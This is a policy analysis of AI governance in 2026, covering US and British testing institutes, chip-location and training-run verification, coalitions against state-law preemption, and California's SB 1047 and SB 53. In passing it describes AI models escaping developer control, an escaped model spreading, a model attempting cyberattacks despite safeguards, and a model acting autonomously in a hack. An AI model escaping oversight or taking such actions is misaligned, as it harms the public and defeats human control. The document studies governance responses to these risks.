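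The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This keeps agencies from using that section to make the voluntary scheme compulsory, but it doesn't bind Congress.

CAISI became less visible after June. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Its next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). More than five weeks later the framework was still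 secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story's claim that the center has stopped publishing its research is too strong, because NIST's news page lists practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, open for comment until February 2027. But all the model assessments listed there for 2026 are of Chinese models. The center scores Chinese models against leading American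 ones, so voters and legislators can see some American results for comparison, but not a full assessment of an American model.

### What the existing body changed

When Mythos put AI testing on the president's agenda, companies were already used to giving early access under their agreements with CAISI. Five leading developers had signed one by the time Trump asked for 30 days of early access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. But it's hard to show that CAISI made the order more likely. Mythos could find thousands of software flaws, which might have led to much the same order without CAISI, and three of the five companies signed only after Mythos appeared.

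The choice of the NSA supports part of Winter and Bullock's case. Under pressure, the government turned to capacity it already had, and the NSA had staff with security clearances and decades of experience with secret work on computer security. This also let officials move fast. They finalized the framework two days after the order's 60-day deadline, although outsiders cannot judge its quality. People who build a new institution hoping a later policy will use it therefore risk losing the job to an older and stronger agency.

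That would matter less if all agencies tested for the same things. The NSA's benchmarks cover cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or tended to escape its developer's control, might fall outside the order. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons, but its evaluations are unclassified and depend on voluntary agreements.

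Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a better-supported body can do without legal powers over companies. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Much of its value is direct, because companies can fix the flaws it finds before criminals use them. Its indirect value is harder to see, since it informs regulators and officials across government but, three years after its founding, still cannot regulate anyone itself.

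The two bodies also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Their partnership let them assess the model within weeks of its release, which governments could not have done if they had started hiring testers that month.

### Tools that an agreement between countries would need

Neither institute can inspect a training run in a country that won't let it in, so neither can do much to ease the fear of foreign rivals. To check what developers elsewhere are doing, Barnett and Scher would start with chips, because frontier training needs many thousands of them, large collections are detectable, and the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies.

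A location check can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that returns within ten milliseconds has come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to make the journey twice. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. An owner who extracted the key could also answer from somewhere else.

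Chip location tracking is the closest to use of the tools described here that rely on new technology. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that would let customers track where their chips are. This will help an honest company manage its equipment but won't catch a smuggler, who can decline to install it. A treaty would need a compulsory version that every party trusted, including those who suspect an American chip company of working with American intelligence.

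A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing, and checking a training run is much harder than locating a chip. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed one method in 2023. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way, and the chips log small pieces of evidence about what they were computing. An inspector picks a stretch of the run at random, repeats it on a trusted machine and checks that the result matches. Repeating a few stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, and a developer who had falsified the record could not know which stretch the inspector would pick.

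Researchers have tried parts of such schemes on small language models, but using them between rival states would be harder. Identical calculations can give slightly different results on different hardware, so an inspector has to tell harmless discrepancies from cheating. The inspector also needs access to data and weights that are among a company's most valuable secrets, unless the check takes place inside equipment that both sides trust. Even a perfect record of one training run does not rule out another on undeclared chips. No government is publicly known to have let a foreign inspector verify a frontier training run in this way.

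Inspection visits need the least invention of any tool, because the technology is ready. Barnett and Scher suggest sending inspectors to a data centre, or reviewing its logs, when cheaper monitoring raises suspicion. The obstacle is consent, especially where AI chips are inside military sites. Governments would also need an inventory of data centres to know where to send inspectors, and Barnett and Scher leave open the question of how many chips nobody could quickly find.

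Delay makes all these tools less useful. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to train a dangerous model, so inspectors have to watch more and smaller sites. Chips already sold without secure monitoring features may stay in use for years, and countries that now import chips may learn to make their own. This seems a stronger argument for starting early than slow hiring is, because hiring late only delays the arrival of experts, while starting late on chips may mean that no version of the tool still works.

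### Bills and plans ready for a crisis

Preparation can also mean writing a plan before there is support for it. In April 2008 two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote "Break the Glass", a plan for the government to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of mortgage assets if the banking system came close to collapse. Congress would hardly have considered it that spring. Lehman Brothers failed in September, and within days the Treasury asked Congress for money to buy such assets. The House rejected the bill at first, but Congress approved $700 billion on 3 October.

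The Treasury soon changed course and put much of the first money directly into banks' shares. The officials had expected to use a different option first, but their April plan had also listed this one. They also worked for the department that would make the request and carry it out, an advantage that outside advocates with a draft bill seldom have.

A finished bill saves time only if the people who control the agenda want roughly what is in it. By the spring of 2026, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to make government testing of AI compulsory. *Radical Optionality* complained in April that people were treating such bills as messages with no serious chance of passing. When Mythos created an opening, the president chose a voluntary order instead.

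Emergency plans raise fewer objections than bills, because they mostly tell people what to do with powers they already have. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the federal government to add AI failures to its existing incident response plans. Ten months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space", as its subtitle put it. Hugging Face was hacked two months after that. The center then published its practices for incidents during training and evaluation, the kind that had just happened. The earlier work may well have helped it respond sooner, but the guidance still came after the hack.

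Guidance for companies also leaves open who would act if an escaped model kept spreading. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous system. Barnett and Scher want a clear chain of command for shutting down training or deployment, and several independent ways to switch off a data centre. A country can fit some of this into its existing emergency systems. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) show that AI developers' safety frameworks correspond to the prevention and monitoring phases of China's general emergency system. They recommend that Chinese regulators make such frameworks mandatory and require tests for catastrophic risks.

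### When capacity serves something else

A government can use the capacity it builds for caution to move faster on AI instead. Three days after his June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). Early access to a model helps officials both find its dangers and put it to military use. Barnett and Scher, who consider a government race to superintelligence extremely dangerous, acknowledge that much of the research for an off switch would also help such a project. The United States could likewise use location checks to verify a treaty with China or to enforce export controls against it.

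Supporters can reply that a government determined to race will build what it needs anyway, while one that becomes worried will find it hard to stop without these tools. This argument is persuasive for tests and inspections, which give a worried official something to act on. It is weaker for early access and secure data centres, which a racing government wants anyway and will probably pay for without encouragement from safety advocates.

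Political control of companies is a related danger, and there were examples in 2026. The administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Winter and Bullock think the government also abused emergency powers in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but they concede that a government might need to take the same actions in a real emergency. In response, they favor measures that add knowledge but not power to coerce, and they want elected politicians to oversee the agencies.

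In these cases the government relied largely on powers that predate AI testing, so abolishing CAISSI would not have protected Anthropic. An independent tester might even offer some protection by showing publicly that a model was less dangerous than officials alleged, or more dangerous than the company admitted. To do this, the tester must be free to publish findings the White House dislikes. Oversight by elected politicians doesn't guarantee that freedom when the president is one of the overseers, and the informal reporting line to the White House makes it less likely.

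Capacity also decays. The American center has had three names and has lost two directors in a single year. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. That is possible, but it could lose both if the next president is less interested. Congress could give the center more protection by writing it into law. Britain's institute has fared better, and both Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and Keir Starmer's Labour one made recruiting researchers from frontier companies a measure of its performance. The American center still kept testing models through these changes, and its agreements with developers grew from two to five under a president who had revoked the order behind the center.

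The objection that preparation can replace action is harder to answer. A minister who has funded a testing institute can point to it whenever somebody asks for a binding rule. Radical optionality is more open to this objection than the off switch is, because it recommends holding back on restrictive rules until the need becomes clear. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day stop being enough, but they do not say what evidence would show that it had. In Barnett and Scher's view, governments that press the off switch too late lose everything. They would therefore have to act on forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do, and people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about the forecasts.

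A government could commit itself in advance by passing a rule that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. For example, a law could require a developer to delay a release if an independent tester found that the model could carry out a major cyberattack unaided. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules of this general kind to keep regulation flexible. Legislators would still have to pass the rule before the emergency, when votes are hardest to get, although they may find it easier to support a restriction that might never apply. The rule would also require a tester that both the developer and the government trusted.

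## Do alliances over other AI problems help against catastrophic risk?

Legislators are much more likely to fight to protect children from chatbots than to fight for a rule that might never apply. Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe therefore join campaigns on child safety, jobs, deepfakes or states' right to pass their own AI laws. They hope to gain allies and contacts in government, and sometimes a law that a later legislature can extend to larger dangers.

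A Utah bill of this kind would make leading developers write a child safety plan, protect whistleblowers and explain how they reduce cybersecurity threats, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*. A legislator who cared only about children could vote for the bill and so support the other two requirements as well.

Opinion research helps explain the appeal of these alliances. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that when messages were tested on 1,063 people, those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and those about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. But someone who joins a campaign about jobs may never support limits on training AI.

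In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued for an alliance at a time when the two camps were mostly attacking each other. People concerned with present harms called extinction a distraction, people concerned with extinction called present harms trivial, and technology lobbyists gained more influence than either. Arnold and Toner listed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons, including more government expertise, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents and clear liability. Many of these are enabling measures that people worried about catastrophe want anyway, so neither camp has to do the other a favour. A campaign about deepfakes is riskier for people worried about catastrophe, because it helps them only if their allies support something else later.

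### The fight over the moratorium

The alliance got its first large test in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main budget bill. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which national law overrides state law. Opposition grew mainly after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who had voted for it, said she had not known it contained the moratorium, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

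The opponents of preemption included the left-wing senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wrote that they could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected because her legislature had just passed a law protecting children. Civil-rights and consumer groups wrote to Congress with concerns about hiring, housing and policing (National Consumer Law Center, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, worked with a children's advocacy group on a petition (Common Sense Media, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*). In *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the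 Need for Federal Leadership* (2025), Longe and Barkley, who support preemption, counted 260 state legislators, 40 attorneys general and more than 100 organisations opposed to it.

Republicans had enough senators to pass the budget bill without Democrats, but Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled over the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who wanted to keep it, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut it to five years and added some exemptions. The deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. At about one in the morning, it became clear that the moratorium lacked the votes. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell moved to strike it, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because by then senators gained nothing by voting for a moratorium that was going to fail.

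Most of the objections had nothing to do with catastrophe, but the result mattered for catastrophic risk. The moratorium would have overridden nearly all state laws specific to AI and put essentially nothing in their place, according to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*. California passed SB 53 later that year, and New York and Illinois passed frontier laws of their own. So the alliance protected the states' freedom to pass laws that many of its members had not been thinking about. The safety groups' contribution is less clear, because the governors and Bannon had their own reasons to object and might have won without them. But joining required little of the safety groups, since everyone in the alliance wanted the same vote.

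### What the members want instead

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts how Republican leaders again failed to attach preemption to a must-pass bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and in it he promised to protect children, copyright and communities. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the promise a political concession in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (2026).

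Concessions to some members could break up the alliance. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* describes how the White House has looked for a deal that would give Congress child safety rules in return for preemption. Senator Blackburn, who moved the amendment against the moratorium, now supports a single federal rulebook that would give AI companies a duty of care towards children and protect creators' rights. Her *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* lists record companies, film studios, songwriters and child safety advocates among the proposal's supporters. Allies who joined over children or copyright can leave once they get those protections, and they have no obligation to help the people worried about catastrophe.

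Most of the alliance nevertheless held together in June 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, gathered more than 130 organisations against it, including the service workers' union SEIU and Public Citizen. In a letter published by Check My Ads, they asked Congress to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. More than 200 state lawmakers also objected, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic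 risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws, ArcaMax reported.

The alliance's members have not agreed on a federal law they would accept in exchange for preemption, or even on what is wrong with AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) separates safety advocates, who fear the technology itself, from "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls it. One populist group, Guardrails Alliance, wants to make taking the AI industry's money a political liability. Public First, the main network of safety campaign funds, has taken $40 million from Anthropic. But Guardrails Alliance also gets money from people who work in the AI industry, so the two groups differ less on this than its goal suggests.

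### Can so broad an alliance make a deal?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the alliance can stop bills but cannot bargain over them. In July 2026, he argued in *The Flood* that the Trahan–Obernolte draft offered real gains in safety, and that safety groups should at least have found the choice difficult. Instead they rejected the draft forcefully, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan in Massachusetts. The advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. They did not discuss the draft's safety provisions.

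Leicht sees two bets behind this. Safety groups expect a better offer if they wait, because states keep passing laws and voters are paying more attention to AI. They have also committed to the allies who defeated the moratorium, most of whom would never trade state laws for rules on frontier models alone. A child safety group, for example, gains little from a federal audit of catastrophic risks if the same bill cancels a state law on chatbots. Leicht doubts that the draft would have passed anyway. Leicht worries more that the next politician who cares about safety but disagrees with the alliance on another issue now expects attack ads for saying so.

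The order of events complicates the story about the advertisements. ARI announced them earlier in the week that the draft came out, when Trahan had said publicly only that a bill was on its way (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). The advertisements could hardly have addressed provisions that the public had not seen. But the timing also suggests that ARI considered preemption reason enough to campaign, whatever else the bill contained, which is close to Leicht's complaint.

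Carson defended the campaign as the work of a broad coalition, and said that Trahan had many ways to pass federal safeguards without overriding state protections for children, civil rights and privacy. But Carson does not rule out preemption. It would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach", Carson told a reporter for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The 130 organisations set a similar condition. They wanted Congress to leave state laws alone until it offered far stronger protection in each area it would take over. So the alliance could accept preemption in return for strong enough federal law, but each new member adds demands. A bill that satisfied the unions, the child safety groups and the artists as well as the safety advocates would be very hard to pass.

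Bullock suggests a narrower deal, in which Congress would replace the states' frontier safety laws with a stronger federal one and leave all their other AI laws alone. Bullock expects that most safety advocates, and other opponents such as child safety groups, would then support the bill or stay neutral, because nobody would be trading away an ally's law. If that is right, the obstacle in June was the breadth of the preemption rather than the breadth of the alliance. Bullock also thinks a court would read the draft as cancelling far more than frontier laws, including a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, so ARI's warnings about children have some basis. Nobody has tested Bullock's prediction. A redraft with narrow preemption would test both it and Leicht's argument, and Leicht would be right about the same organisations if they fought that bill just as hard.

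Leicht takes seriously the reply that Democrats will drive technology regulation and cannot win against unions and child safety groups, so safety advocates have to stay on their side. Even so, Leicht would rather have many separate safety organisations, each able to speak to a different part of politics, than one alliance with one strategy. The bet on waiting has gone reasonably well since July. By late November, after technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, Congress was considering a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But Congress may not pass one, and frontier developers have no federal duties in the meantime.

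### Solving the stated problem and stopping

Even a successful alliance may produce the wrong laws. Samin (2023), in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, argued that rules not aimed at existential risk could make that risk harder to address. Suppose advocates persuade a government to act because chatbots can be tricked into helping with biological weapons. Companies spend heavily on the problem and solve it, and the government considers the matter closed. The companies then keep training more capable systems until one pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it.

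The advocates would by then have to reopen the law. Officials would need to keep listening after the bill had passed, accept that a different and larger danger existed, and forgive the advocates for having worried about it all along without saying so. The advocates would also have to again persuade everyone who had supported the law for its original purpose, including some who would have been promised the economic benefits of AI once that purpose was met. Samin thought it simpler and more honest to explain the real danger from the beginning, since politicians can follow the argument.

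Commenters on the post mostly rejected the choice. One pointed out that advocates can push for acceptable policies, such as testing before release, and still mention extinction, while gaining experience and contacts for later. Another argued that a law aimed only at extinction would use up a lot of political capital without addressing what voters already worry about, and that simple early rules work as experiments for more complex ones.

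A third put numbers on the disagreement. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI advances slowly enough to give warnings, and that modest regulation has a 50 percent chance of working in that case and none otherwise. Its overall chance of success is 40 percent, compared with 5 percent for a strategy that works equally well however fast AI advances. With these figures, modest regulation is the better choice whenever the chance of slow progress is above 10 percent, so the result depends little on the 80 percent and much more on the 50 percent. Samin disputed the 50 percent, because a modest law that makes a stronger one harder to pass has a much smaller chance of working.

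Samin soon softened this position after talking to people who work in policy, writing in a comment that it might be fine to use other risks to gain access to policymakers and then raise existential risk as well. But the same conversations had confirmed some of Samin's worries, including that clumsy approaches to policymakers had already done damage. According to a later note on the post, it no longer fully represents Samin's views.

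The objection about trust depends on how open advocates are about their motives. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, complained in a single sentence that AI ravages families, eliminates jobs and threatens to replace humans altogether (Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*). Someone who reads that is unlikely to be surprised later by the institute's motives, but a Massachusetts voter who saw only the advertisement with the vigil might be.

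### Did the 2023 executive order polarise the issue?

Some people in AI safety suspect that President Biden's 2023 executive order did lasting harm by mixing extinction risk with present-day concerns that already divided the two parties. In their view, Republicans came to see the whole subject as a Democratic cause, and advocates lost support they would need later.

Before Trump revoked the order, Leicht (2024) made a similar argument about alliances in general in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. In Europe, safety advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but when the whole Act was at risk they ended up defending it alongside a broad civil-society coalition that was unpopular with industry and the right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let opponents portray the bill's supporters as people protecting their own jobs. Leicht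 thought that government testing institutes had brought many of the same benefits with far fewer of these political drawbacks.

Trump's revocation of the order fits the suspicion but is weak evidence for it, since a new president might well have revoked a predecessor's order on AI whatever it covered. Polls give little sign of lasting damage among voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) called partisan differences negligible. In its sample of 1,007 likely voters, support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings. The institute favours regulation, but most of its policy questions set each option against the strongest objection to it.

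Mixing the two kinds of risk did not seem to put conservatives off either. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a story that began with jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face hack and ended with future catastrophes worked with all the groups. Focus groups are small, and they cannot show how people would have reacted in 2023 to an order from Biden.

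Politicians matter more to the claim than voters do. Many Republicans opposed the moratorium only months after Trump revoked Biden's order, and Trump signed an order on testing frontier models less than a year and a half after the revocation. If Biden's order polarised Republican politicians, the effect was too weak to prevent either of these. The claim could still be partly true, because Republicans might have acted sooner without Biden's order.

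Elections may now divide the parties more than the order did. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). According to Gage, the Democrats whom the Public First network supported won in November, but most of its Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so the losses are weak evidence of what voters thought of the candidates' views on AI. Still, the network has fewer Republican allies in Congress than it spent money to elect.

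### Does one worry drive out another?

Critics of the extinction argument have long feared that concern about catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, which would make alliances harder to sustain. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and some British. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

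The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points, though the third experiment gave only weak support for this. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause immediate harms.

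One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that some would look true by chance. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance.

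This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care much less about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterwards. It is less informative about alliances, because people who campaign on child safety in the hope of reducing catastrophic risk need to know whether discussing present harms raises or lowers concern about catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi concentrate on the reverse. Survey respondents can also rate every risk as serious, whereas a legislator with one bill to sponsor has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considers the effects on institutions, funding and regulators' attention an open question. A committee that spends its autumn on a chatbot bill has less time for one on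 frontier models, even if all its members are worried about both.

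## What can a proposal achieve if it does not pass?

Officials may return to parts of a bill after it fails. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2026, he asked state agencies how to put parts of it into law.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) relied on liability. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

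The Attorney General could have sued developers that broke these rules. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The bill applied to a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, plus damages. To judge whether a developer had been careful enough, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of its competitors. A company that did much less than the others would have taken a legal risk even if no regulator had written a standard.

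In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous, and applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large ones. He accepted that California might need its own law but wanted one based on evidence, and he convened a group of experts to provide that evidence. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had vocally opposed SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024), so Newsom almost certainly did not choose the group to revive the bill.

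In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They argued that policymakers should be able to see AI developers' own findings about risk, citing how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. They also favoured mandatory incident reports from developers and thresholds that governments can revise. The report did not endorse any particular bill, according to Sen. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. But Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put several of its recommendations into SB 53.

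Legislators then weakened SB 53 to meet objections. *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that they removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some incident categories to events that cause actual harm. In November 2026, Newsom announced recommendations that included several of the missing provisions.

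| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Developer chooses the content | State sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Independent testing from training to deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | State can also order a shutdown in an emergency |
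| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even without harm | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | More kinds of incident |
| Liability | Penalties tied to training cost, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Not in the governor's announcement |

### Did the failed bill cause the later law?

SB 1047 clearly led to the working group, because Newsom convened the group in response to the bill he was vetoing. The bill also supplied part of SB 53. Wiener's first version of SB 53, in early 2025, came before the group had reported and consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, both from SB 1047.

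The disclosure duties are harder to credit to SB 1047. Leading companies had already promised to publish safety policies, the European Union had put similar duties into law, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California's passed SB 53. Of the two laws, only the European one is an independent comparison, because New York's legislators had watched the fight in California. California would probably have adopted some disclosure rule within a few years without SB 1047.

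SB 1047 may have delayed a disclosure law. If Wiener had begun with a bill like SB 53, Newsom might have signed it in 2024. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor's office had not offered its criticisms in time to amend the bill. But industry might have found a disclosure bill much less acceptable in 2024, before the legislature had passed something stronger. Both Wiener and Newsom said that SB 1047 had drawn attention to the risks of AI, but each had a reason to say so, since Wiener was consoling supporters and Newsom was softening a veto.

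The second revival of SB 1047's ideas, in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), is easier to trace than the first. The order asked for recommendations on a "kill switch" for frontier models, auditors stationed inside the largest developers, and a definition of incidents that would cover the recent hacks. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that some of these ideas came from the vetoed bill and attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

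The hacks therefore explain the timing, and SB 1047 helps explain the content, which is the pattern Kingdon described. Officials could have thought of a kill switch without the bill, but they had a text that both houses had already passed.

The recommendations go further than SB 1047 in one respect. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. None of the recommendations is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

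### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law, but other proposals have had almost no chance of adoption when their supporters made them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to the findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft U.S. Senate bill.

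No leading company paused, but in April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied that they agreed with the letter's core message, though not with its more alarmist statements, and promised rules for very powerful AI. That June, Parliament added rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT to its version of the Act. Its members had already been debating such rules before the letter, so the letter may mainly have added urgency.

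Americans also became more concerned about AI. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Millions of people began using ChatGPT in those months, and in May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a second public statement, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The polls don't show how much each of these influenced opinion.

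The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence dropped the six-month limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The poll was conducted before the statement came out, so it is evidence of existing support rather than of the statement's influence.

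Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 whose Senate draft quotes both documents in its findings as reasons to stop building AI data centres. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

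Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might already be AGI. Opponents can therefore plausibly say the bill would outlaw products people already use, which the 2025 statement did not obviously do.

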